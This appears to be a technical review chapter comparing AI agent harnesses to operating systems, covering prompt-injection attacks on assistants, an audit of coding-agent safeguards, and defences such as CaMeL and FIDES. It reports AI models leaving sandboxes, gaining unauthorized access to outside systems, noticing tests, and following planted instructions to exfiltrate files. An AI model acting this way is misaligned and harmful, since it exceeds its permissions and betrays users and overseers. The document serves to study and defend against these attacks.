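The settings determine how much a sandbox protects. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including the payroll file, until the manager denies access to it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands outside the sandbox. A command that fails inside the sandbox can also run outside it with the user's approval, and a user tired of approval requests may agree without checking. Administrators can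 turn off both exceptions.

For Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people who may not know how to judge a shell command, Anthropic used a stronger boundary. It originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, so nothing outside could approve an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond to the user. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine, while the code that the agent executes still runs inside it.

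This boundary failed to protect some data even though it worked as designed. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its proxy allowed that address. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for an Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests with the session's own credential.

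Anthropic concludes from this that the existing isolation tools, including seccomp and the software that runs the virtual machines, had been dependable, while the proxy it built itself had failed. But the host had no ready-made way to distinguish the user's Anthropic account from the attacker's, so using more of the operating system would not have removed the need for a proxy.

### The case study of four assistants

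Pirch and colleagues tested personal assistants that combine the problems of inherited authority and third-party code. An assistant like OpenClaw can hold the user's passwords for email, calendars and other services, and can access local files. It can also install skills, which are packages of instructions for a task that sometimes include programs. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. OpenClaw itself had over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities within about five months of its release, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity ones.

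The researchers chose four agents with different designs. OpenClaw has the most features. IronClaw is a rewrite that puts security first, and Nanobot keeps its core loop to fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, leaves OpenClaw unchanged and runs it inside a container. The researchers then looked for protections that operating systems normally offer:

| Protection | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
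|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each tool's work | no | no | no | no |
| Sandbox | off by default | only for tools it calls directly | off by default | around the whole agent |
| Network filtering | no | list of allowed addresses for tools | no | yes |
| Small core | no | no | yes | no |
| Protected logs | no | no | no | partly |

Permissions for individual skills were also limited. IronClaw, for example, had four broad ones, such as reading files in the workspace. No agent had a reliable way to separate instructions from data in the model's context. IronClaw's core was written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors but doesn't help with prompt injection or a badly chosen permission.

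For the case study, Pirch and colleagues prepared 16 attacks in which the attacker could only send the agent messages or supply a malicious skill. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, and the researchers restored the machine to the same state before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded events such as writes to a protected file, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's own report. They used the agents' recommended settings and turned on Nanobot's sandbox. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

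These are the numbers of successful attacks, out of those that applied to each agent:

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unapproved commands or code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Data of other users or skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protected files, settings and passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
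| Unauthorized contact with outsiders | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. The three agents that ran with some form of sandbox stopped 13 of 15 attacks on protected files, settings and passwords, while OpenClaw stopped none. The two attacks that succeeded against the sandboxed agents exploited small gaps to change IronClaw's settings and extract NemoClaw's system prompt. IronClaw's total was also low because it has fewer features, so four of the attacks had nothing to target.

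Two attacks worked on every agent. One person who was allowed to message the agent could obtain another person's private data, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to people who had never contacted it. The first closely matches the inner-platform effect. Each agent served several users under one operating-system account, just as the loan program of 2006 kept all its users' "tables" in a few real ones. The kernel therefore couldn't keep those users separate. Running a separate process and account for each person would have restored that separation.

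OpenClaw's results depended heavily on the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, although the researchers did not reword the failed attacks, to save money. GPT-5.5 made much less difference to IronClaw, where 6 of the original 7 attacks still worked. Some of the protection came from GPT-5.5 refusing a request that OpenClaw's code would have carried out, and a cleverly worded message may overcome such a refusal. The study shows that these attacks are possible, but it does not show how often they would succeed in daily use.

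Most of the recommended fixes are familiar from operating systems. Skills should declare the permissions they need, and the harness should check those permissions at every tool call. A skill should not be able to replace a trusted tool with its own version. One network filter should cover web browsing, email, messages and shell commands, since an attacker can otherwise switch to an unfiltered route. Skills should be able to add to the harness's logs but not edit or delete them. Existing systems supply much of this, including network filters and Linux's append-only files.

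Other repairs need new work, such as giving each tool only the context it needs and labelling text with its source. Pirch and colleagues also point out that each agent had some protections the others lacked, so combining these protections would make all of them safer.

### "Read this message but do not forward it"

Harness developers have a good reason not to leave permissions to the operating system. Ordinary file permissions are set per account and per file, which is too coarse for some rules. Suppose a customer's lawyer sends a confidential letter about a debt. The manager wants the agent to read the letter and note when the customer will pay, but not to forward it. File permissions can control whether the agent reads the letter, but once the letter is in its context, the agent can copy it into an email, which the kernel handles like any other outgoing data. Blocking the network would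 stop the agent from forwarding the letter, but also from sending reminders.

Ji and colleagues describe a related problem on phones. One Android app has access to the user's Gmail credentials, and another has access to the internet. Neither can leak the credentials alone, but the first can pass them to the second. An agent with tools for reading and sending mail already has both kinds of access, and it needs both to do its job.

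A user who approves each email could catch the forwarded letter, but only if they knew what the agent had read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links an action to the earlier steps and shows their combined effect. Setting permissions in advance is also hard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 research proposals and 5 commercial agents, which found that a permission may no longer fit when the situation changes. The manager might allow emails to the customer's lawyer in March but want to stop them after a dispute in April.

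A rule like this doesn't meet the first condition of the four-part test, because ordinary operating-system permissions don't offer the function. A harness that builds it adds something new, and researchers have proposed rules that track information from one tool to the next. The reply doesn't apply to the failures in Pirch and colleagues' study that involved protected settings, stored passwords or logs that an attacker could erase, because operating systems have long been able to restrict access to those.

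The host can also enforce part of the forwarding rule. The harness could have a model read the letter in a separate process that the operating system keeps off the network, and reject any answer that isn't a payment date. A misled model could still return the wrong date, but it couldn't pass on the letter.

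## An audit of 116 operating-system mechanisms in coding agents

Pirch and colleagues tested personal assistants and left out coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Li and colleagues examined coding agents in October 2026. They started from a list of what an operating system does and looked for each item in the agents, so they could also record what the agents lack. Most studies of agent security start from known attacks or an agent's parts.

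### The checklist and its verdicts

The audit's list of 116 mechanisms comes from standard textbooks and is divided into 19 groups, such as processes, files, networking and time. Li and colleagues looked for a counterpart to each mechanism in the documentation and any public source code of five agent systems, and in research papers from 2022 to 2026. The five systems were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and the open platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT. They treat the model as the processor, so they audited only the harness and the parts of the host it uses.

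They sorted the mechanisms as follows:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent ("isomorphic") | works essentially as it does in an operating system | reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | the agent has the function, but only the model's obedience or an avoidable check protects it | a path check in the file tool | 26 |
| Missing | no counterpart | a memory limit for each task | 65 |
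| Mutated | the function exists but works differently | resuming a session restores its text, not its running state | 14 |

These four counts add up to 116. A fifth verdict, "novel", marks problems specific to agents and applies to nine mechanisms that already have another verdict. Six of the nine are missing, two mutated and one degraded. A spending limit on tokens, for example, is both missing and novel, because an agent that runs out of tokens has used up money as well as computing power.

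Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor distinguish an equivalent mechanism from a degraded one, and a rule in the prompt fails all three. Li and colleagues consider a degraded mechanism the most dangerous kind, because the system appears protected.

Li and colleagues apply the third criterion more loosely than Anderson did. Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to analyze completely, while Li and colleagues ask whether someone can check the policy in advance. A sandbox around the agent therefore passes, although it relies on a kernel far too large for Anderson's test. Hooks are programs that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block it. Li and colleagues count these as equivalent too, despite giving them only partial marks for verifiability. A stricter audit might find even fewer than 11 equivalents.

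Seven of the 11 mechanisms are ordinary functions, such as reading files. The other four are protections: hooks, separate memory for each process, virtual machines and sandboxes. All four act at the boundary between the agent and its host, and the host supplies the last three. The missing mechanisms are mostly protections inside the agent. They include 9 of the 12 file mechanisms, 5 of the 6 networking mechanisms and all 6 mechanisms for limiting and tracking resource use.

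### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Documentation doesn't always show whether code enforces a boundary or the prompt merely describes it, so Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments, covering 25 of the mechanisms, on Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. All three harnesses used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each run started in a fresh container without internet access and took its task from the command line, with no user to answer questions.

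In scripted runs, a script issued fixed tool calls in place of the model. These runs show whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model outputs. In the other main kind of run, the real model chose the actions, and the researchers usually ran each test five times. They also varied the permission mode, from the default to a "bypass" mode without the usual permission checks.

Li and colleagues judged results by the files and processes in the container, not by the agent's report. This mattered because one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. They also list nine pitfalls, each of which produced at least one false result before they corrected it.

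These are some of the main results:

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool can write outside the project in bypass mode | yes | yes | no |
| Shell can write outside the project in bypass mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Built-in web tool can reach an internal machine | no | has no such tool | no |
| Shell can reach an internal machine | yes | yes | yes |
| Forged session record loads as a user message | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs |
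| Sub-agent has the same write access as its parent | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Stopping a background task | reports success, but the process keeps running | works | has no stop tool |
| Agent accepts a false time from a tool | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |

**Files.** In bypass mode, only Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder. It also blocked attempts to do so through a link or `..` (the parent folder). Under all three harnesses, a shell command could still write outside the folder. When the real model had to write such a file in Gemini CLI, with no attacker involved, it ended up using the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused.

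Li and colleagues conclude too broadly that harnesses put their checks in individual tools rather than around the whole process. In the other two modes, Codex's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval request both worked. Codex's sandbox restricts the process itself, so it also applies to the shell. The result still matters for the many users who work without permission checks.

**Network access.** An internal machine is one that outsiders can't reach directly, such as a company's database server. The built-in web tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI refused to contact one, but a shell command reached it in both of them and in Codex. With the real model, the agent reached the machine in all five Codex runs and one of five Gemini CLI runs, but never tried in Claude Code. All three harnesses used the same model, so the difference probably comes from their instructions and tools. Codex has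 no web tool of its own, so the model has to use the shell.

Li and colleagues found that each agent could change its own settings file in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in its file-editing mode. Claude Code keeps its list of denied actions in such a file. The researchers did not test whether the harness then applied the changes.

Li and colleagues found that when a second model approves an agent's actions, a failed reply from that model blocks the action. But they also found that the agent being judged writes some of the text the second model reads.

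### Forged records and false times

Li and colleagues added a forged record to each harness's saved transcript and then resumed the session. In all 24 runs where the record had the right format, the harness loaded it into the context as a message from the user. In 18 control runs with the wrong format, the harness ignored the record. The harnesses therefore check a record's format but not who wrote it.

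An attacker could forge a record of the manager approving every refund in the transcript of the agent that chases unpaid bills. The attacker would need permission to change the transcript file, so Li and colleagues don't call this an exploit. But in bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex both let the agent rewrite its own transcript. A prompt injection in one session could therefore plant a fake user message for the next, though the researchers did not test this whole sequence. Resuming a session did not restore its earlier permission mode, which limits the damage such a message could cause.

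Text the agent wrote to a memory file also appeared in the model's context in the next session under all three harnesses, and a note in the user's general memory file appeared in every project. Deleting the file did not remove the text completely, because the transcript still had a copy.

The experiments on time show why it helps to start from a list of operating-system mechanisms. Existing classifications of agent attacks have no category for time, but every operating system has a clock that ordinary programs can read but not change. An agent receives the date as text, either in its instructions or from a tool. If that text is false, the agent might accept an expired certificate or deploy software while the company has forbidden changes.

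Li and colleagues first put a false date in a note and gave the agent tasks of both kinds. The note changed no action in 30 runs, because the agent ran the `date` command and used the computer's clock. They then had a tool return a false time. The agent accepted it in all 15 runs, and used the correct date in 15 control runs where the tool returned the correct time. The agent could have compared the tool's time with the clock but didn't. An agent without a shell may have no other time to compare it with.

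### Background tasks and sub-agents

Claude Code can run a command in the background and give the model an ID for it. When the script used that ID to stop a task, Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. If the task were sending reminder emails, customers would keep receiving them after the user thought it had stopped. Codex stopped its tasks correctly by sending Ctrl-C to the terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background tasks but had no tool for stopping them, and its IDs referred to the shell that had started each command, not the command itself.

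Linux already gives every process its own ID and can report whether that process still exists. A task list that loses track of a running process therefore guarantees less than the Linux feature it copies.

The evidence on sub-agents is weaker. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. A new Linux process also normally inherits its parent's account and permissions, so harnesses are no worse than the host in this respect. Chromium follows the safer practice of reducing a process's access before it handles anything untrusted. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code supports separate permissions for sub-agents, so the experiment shows the default behavior.

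A sub-agent's report reaches its parent with a label that identifies the sender. Li and colleagues had a sub-agent include a false label in its report. Claude Code rewrote the label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the whole report in a JSON string so that nothing inside could pass for a real label. In Codex, the false label looked the same as a genuine one. The researchers did not measure whether the parent treated the false label as genuine. When ordinary processes communicate, the kernel can identify the sender without relying on the message's text.

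### How much weight the counts can bear

The experiments confirmed 16 of the 25 verdicts and refined seven. The other two, on process IDs and sender identification, changed from missing to degraded because the harnesses had a version of each. The total of 65 missing mechanisms already reflects these corrections.

Of the 116 verdicts, 84 rest only on the researchers' reading of how the products work. Experiments tested 25 of the mechanisms. Published measurements, attacks or documentation cover 10, including three that the experiments also tested. "Missing" means the researchers found no counterpart, so one piece of code they overlooked could change a verdict.

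Li and colleagues estimate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed as often as the tested ones. Their rate of two in 25 favors this estimate, because both changes were to mechanisms first judged missing, and only 13 of the tested mechanisms had that verdict. If two in every 13 of the 54 untested missing verdicts were also wrong, about 57 mechanisms, or 49%, would still be missing. The true error rate may be lower, because the researchers gave priority to testing mechanisms that the documentation left in doubt. The exact number is uncertain, but most of the gaps would remain under any plausible correction.

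A more serious problem with the checklist is its assumption that an agent needs everything an operating system has. An agent that chases unpaid bills needs a reliable record of its actions, but it has little use for a debugger that pauses it at every step or a file that preserves its memory after a crash. Li and colleagues' own list of open problems leaves out 20 of the 105 mechanisms that are not equivalent.

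The checklist also counts some gaps more than once. For five of the 65 missing mechanisms, the explanation is only a reference to another entry. Control groups, for instance, appear under both isolation and resource limits. The 56% of mechanisms that are missing therefore doesn't measure how much of an operating system's protection agents have lost, especially since one missing mechanism may be more dangerous than ten others.

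The study also reports no attack rates, because its experiments test whether a boundary holds when the agent tries to cross it, not how often an attacker can make the agent try. The real-model samples are also small. If something happens in all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency extends down to 57%, so Li and colleagues report only that they saw no exception in five runs. This uncertainty doesn't affect the scripted results in the same way, because the harness runs the same code each time.

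Claude Code and Gemini CLI ran with a model from another company, so their results with that model may not match what users see with Claude or Gemini. The products also ran without a user, who would normally answer approval requests. Later versions of any of the three products may behave differently.

### Rebuilt, never built or left to the host

The four-part test divides these mechanisms differently from Li and colleagues' verdicts. An inner platform must reimplement a function of its host and offer weaker guarantees than the host does. Only the 26 degraded and 14 mutated mechanisms can meet both conditions, so at most 40 of the 116, about a third, are candidates for the inner-platform effect.

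Some of the 40 fit the inner-platform effect well. An operating system's kernel can keep a record that the programs it observes cannot change, but the agents could change their own transcripts. An operating system can also suspend a program and continue it with its memory and open files intact, whereas a harness restores only the conversation. Others, such as scheduling, don't fit. Li and colleagues classify scheduling as mutated because the model chooses the next action after reading untrusted text. That creates a risk, but an agent is meant to choose actions based on what it reads, which a kernel's scheduler can't do.

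The harnesses don't have even a poor copy of the 65 missing mechanisms. For example, they cannot detect two agents waiting for each other forever, and they have no standard way to sign skills. Li and colleagues attribute these gaps to the designers' different assumptions. Operating-system designers assume that a running program may be hostile, while harness developers assumed that the model would cooperate and added tools, memory and scheduled tasks as separate product features. A missing mechanism can cause as much damage as a bad copy, but the developer can't fix it by deleting code and must either build the protection or find a way to use the host's.

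The host often still protects the agent as a whole. No harness in the experiments offered a memory limit, but Linux control groups can cap the memory of the agent and everything it starts. The audit also lists file permissions as missing, although the kernel stops the agent from opening files that the user's account can't read. Li and colleagues count these protections as missing because the host's versions don't separate tasks inside the agent. For the same reason, sandboxing the whole agent doesn't change any of their verdicts.

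Their rule makes sense for an agent that handles invoices, private email and medical appointments in one process. It overstates the loss for someone who starts a new container for each task, because the boundary around the agent is then also the boundary around the task, and the host enforces it. Running each agent as an ordinary process, as Quine does, would recover some of the missing separation without new security code.

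Separate processes don't protect secrets if they all run under the same account. In one experiment, a process could read another's environment variables, where programs often keep API keys. Linux normally allows this between processes of the same user. When Li and colleagues asked the real model to read such a key, it printed the key in all five runs in Codex and in four of five in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI, it masked the key every time. Separate accounts would have blocked the attempt in all three tools.

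### Five problems without a direct counterpart

Li and colleagues identify five problems that operating-system defences can't solve in their present form, because each defence relies on a property that agents lack:

- The agent can write its own audit log.
- A resumed session trusts whatever is in the transcript.
- The agent has no clock that it can rely on.
- Errors arrive as ordinary text, which an attacker may have written.
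- Tokens are both computing power and money, so using them up causes a financial loss.

They add that a defence could work once developers restored the missing property. The host can supply most of what is missing for the first three problems. The harness could send its log to a program running under another account that lets the agent add entries but not change old ones. It could sign each saved session with a key that the agent can't read, and reject any altered transcript. It could compare deadlines with the computer's clock in ordinary code instead of asking the model for the date. These three problems are therefore closer to lost guarantees than to new needs.

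Error messages are harder to replace with fixed codes. An operating system returns a code, such as the one for "permission denied", and the program's developer decides in advance how to respond. A model can often correct a failed tool call because the message explains what was wrong. Replacing that text with a code would give attackers one less way in, but it would also make it harder for the agent to recover. A harness could handle the common errors itself and show the model only those that need interpretation.

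Limiting token use is also a partly new problem. Quotas are old, but the kernel doesn't measure how many tokens a model request uses, so the harness or the provider has to apply the limit, as Quine does.

### Good behaviour in place of enforcement

In several experiments a check was missing, but nothing went wrong because the model behaved sensibly. The clearest example is the test for lost updates, in which the agent read a file, another program changed it, and the agent then wrote its own version. In the scripted runs, shell commands erased the other program's change under all three harnesses, as did the file tools in Codex and Gemini CLI. Only Claude Code's file tool detected the change and refused to write.

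With the real model, the other program's change survived in all 99 valid runs. The model either read the file again before writing or added its text to the end. Another 12 runs were inconclusive because the agent never finished writing. Someone could reasonably argue that a harness doesn't need a check if the model always does one or the other.

Ninety-nine successes are good evidence about this model and these tasks, but they don't rule out failures. With the method that Li and colleagues used for their five-run samples, the highest plausible failure rate after *n* successes and no failures is:

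*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96

For 99 runs this gives 3.7%. The rate could also change with a new model, a longer context or a file that contains an injected instruction. A version check in the file tool doesn't depend on any of these, but it covers only writes made through that tool.

Newer models behave much better in some tests. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The improvement probably extends to the generally available Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with additional safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

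A fall from 39% to 3.1% would prevent many incidents, but it would not guarantee that an agent stays in the sandbox. If each scenario carried an independent 3.1% risk, an agent that faced 50 of them would have a 79% chance of leaving the sandbox at least once. The risk on a normal day is presumably lower, because ordinary work offers fewer opportunities to leave than a test designed to provide them. But an attacker can look for the unusual situation in which the model fails and create it repeatedly, and the average rate is a poor guide to the risk in that situation.

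The test result may also differ from the rate in real use. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a separate set of automated audits. Anthropic analysed Mythos 5.2's internal activity in these audits and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 3.1% could therefore be too low, and the published figures don't allow a correction.

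Two sets of incidents show what can happen when a boundary is missing and only the model's own judgment limits what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

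In the other set, a testing partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The search covered many kinds of transcript, not only runs with internet access, so these figures don't give a failure rate. No code enforced the prompt's description of the network. A working network block would have prevented the unauthorized access whatever the models concluded about where they were.

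Training a model to follow trusted instructions more reliably doesn't create such a block. Li and colleagues graded 11 kinds of defence by Anderson's criteria. Four work through the model's input or training, including methods that teach it to rank instructions by source. None of these is tamper-proof, because an attacker's text reaches the same model that must apply the rule. The other seven work outside the model, and all can resist tampering if they cover every route to the protected resource.

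Enforced boundaries can have flaws too. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity. Once developers fix such a flaw, no model can exploit it, whatever the prompt. Until then, a model that rarely tries to leave the sandbox is less likely to reach the files outside.

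## Protections that existing platforms do not supply

A critic who calls the harness an inner platform has to show that the host already offers what the harness builds. The host has no equivalent for some of the protections that agents need.

The confidential letter about a debt shows three of these gaps. An operating system can keep the agent from opening the letter, but once the text is in the context, the operating system cannot mark one sentence as an instruction and the next as information. Zou and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the application runs it. A firewall that filters network packets doesn't detect the attack because the packets are valid. In the same way, a tool result that contains a prompt injection is valid data and breaks no rule about system calls.

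The operating system also cannot detect when a reply conveys the letter's meaning. If the agent paraphrases the letter in an email to another customer, the two texts may share no sentences. Researchers have tracked private data inside ordinary programs, including Android apps with TaintDroid, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a precedent. But a model's output can depend on any part of its input, and no method yet traces that dependence precisely.

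Finally, the operating system cannot undo a sent email. A harness that adds any of these functions does something the existing platform does not, so it does not meet the first condition of the four-part test. This defence covers only the missing functions. Steinder and Franke, who think agents need a new platform layer, still leave isolation to Kubernetes and storage to ordinary file systems.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

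CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, addresses the first two gaps. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the system, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program for the whole task in a restricted version of Python.
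2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables, which the planning model never reads.
3. If the program needs a fact from free text, such as an address in a message, the interpreter sends the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
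5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant policies. A policy is a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the finance manager asks an agent to send Ana Ruiz her account statement, using the address she posted in the company's support channel. The planning model might write this program, adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues:

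```python
messages = read_channel("support")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    f"Find Ana Ruiz's email address in: {messages}",
    EmailAddress)
statement = get_statement("Ana Ruiz")
send_email(address, statement)
```

An attacker has posted a message in the channel with a false address for Ana and an instruction to send every other customer's statement to that address too. The instruction has no effect, because the program was already written and sends only one statement. The quarantined model does return the false address, but the interpreter has recorded that it came from a channel where anyone can post. If the company's policy requires a statement's recipient to come from the user's request or the customer database, the interpreter blocks the email.

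*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL as a short program in a formal language and runs a similar attack. The recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its untrusted label, and the injected prompt cannot change the subject or body of the outgoing email.

The company's policy would also have blocked Ana's real address, because she posted it in the same channel. The manager would have to type it in or find it in the database.

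The same policy misses other attacks. Suppose the manager asks the agent to email the finance team a summary of customers' replies. One customer writes that the summary should list their bill as paid, and the quarantined model lists it that way. The recipients come from the manager's request, so the policy allows the email, and the finance team stops trying to collect payment. A stricter policy could also require the email's text to come from trusted sources, but then the agent could never send a summary of customers' replies.

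Ji and colleagues got a similar attack past CaMeL in a smart-home test. The owner asked the agent to give front-door access to their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to that message. CaMeL made the right plan, read the message and gave the attacker access. A policy that accepted only trusted IDs would have stopped the attack but also kept the daughter out. CaMeL can record which message an ID came from, but not whether the ID belongs to the daughter.

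More specific rules about sources help when the user has named the right source. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, while a message from elsewhere supplies a different account number. The system requires the recipient to come from the bill, so it refuses to pay the other account, but it would still pay a criminal who had forged the bill.

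### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. Its attacks hide instructions in tool results. AgentDojo measures how often the attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent completes.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report that the original 2025 tests on AgentDojo found CaMeL much more secure than earlier defences, at a comparatively modest cost in completed tasks. One of these researchers also worked on CaMeL. In October 2026 they published a new test on MultiAgentDojo, their own version of the benchmark, in which an orchestrator divides each task among sub-agents. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack for each model. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

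| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two most vulnerable models. Without CaMeL, few attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. But the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite larger tests in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. A company that uses GPT-5.5 would add CaMeL for its guarantee, since these scores show no improvement.

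The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data. They don't show how many more attacks a good set of policies would stop, or how many legitimate tasks it would block.

Even without policies, CaMeL made agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, it reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These losses occurred even though the researchers had described the format of every tool's result, a step Rai also found important for agents that write code.

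CaMeL can also be slow. Li, Cao and Xiao measured its running time at 12.95 times that of an unprotected agent, compared with 1.63 times for their own system, ToolFence. They were testing a competitor, and only on a subset of tasks, but the difference is large.

### How untrusted data becomes an instruction

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in MultiAgentDojo exploited the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate it with a request to send Julie, a coworker, a summary of job applicants' details. The orchestrator gets the details from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarize them, and asks a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker has hidden in the database an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

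The database agent and the orchestrator both treat this text as data. But the orchestrator includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as its user's instructions. The notification agent's planning model therefore adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. The group has failed to keep instructions and data apart even though each agent followed CaMeL's rules.

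The researchers prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes only that users can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass the result to another tool or agent.

The extended version splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the contents of the variables. Programmers prevent SQL injection in much the same way, by sending the database a command and the user's data separately. The extension reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

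CaMeL may also reveal information through side channels, which are ways to infer a secret without receiving it. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that some remain, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). For example, if a program visits a public website only when a confidential letter mentions a lawsuit, the website's owner can learn about the lawsuit from the visit.

### A smaller interpreter with stronger guarantees

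CaMeL, a small interpreter inside an agent, reimplements Python's variables, conditions and function calls but supports less of the language. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues note that it excludes arbitrary `while` loops. CaMeL therefore looks like a good example of the inner-platform effect.

But a copy that can express less than the original can still guarantee more. In ordinary Python, the variable `address` contains only text, with no record that a stranger supplied it, and Python runs `send_email` without checking a policy. CaMeL records where the value came from and checks a policy before it runs the call. It also restores the ability, lost in ordinary tool calls, to pass one tool's exact result to another without having a model copy it. CaMeL therefore does not meet the third condition of the four-part test, that the copy guarantees less than the original.

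Like the path check in `read_file`, CaMeL's policies would protect little if the agent also had an unrestricted shell.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES, a 2025 system from Microsoft, uses information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s. Every piece of data has a label, and anything derived from it inherits the label's restrictions. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model choose its next step after each tool result, as in an ordinary agent.

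One part of the label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who could read both may read the result. Suppose the manager and the lawyer may read the confidential letter, while the manager and Ana may read her account record:

{manager, lawyer} ∩ {manager, Ana} = {manager}

An email based on both could go only to the manager. FIDES can therefore enforce "read this message but do not forward it", even if the agent paraphrases the letter, as long as the letter is labeled correctly.

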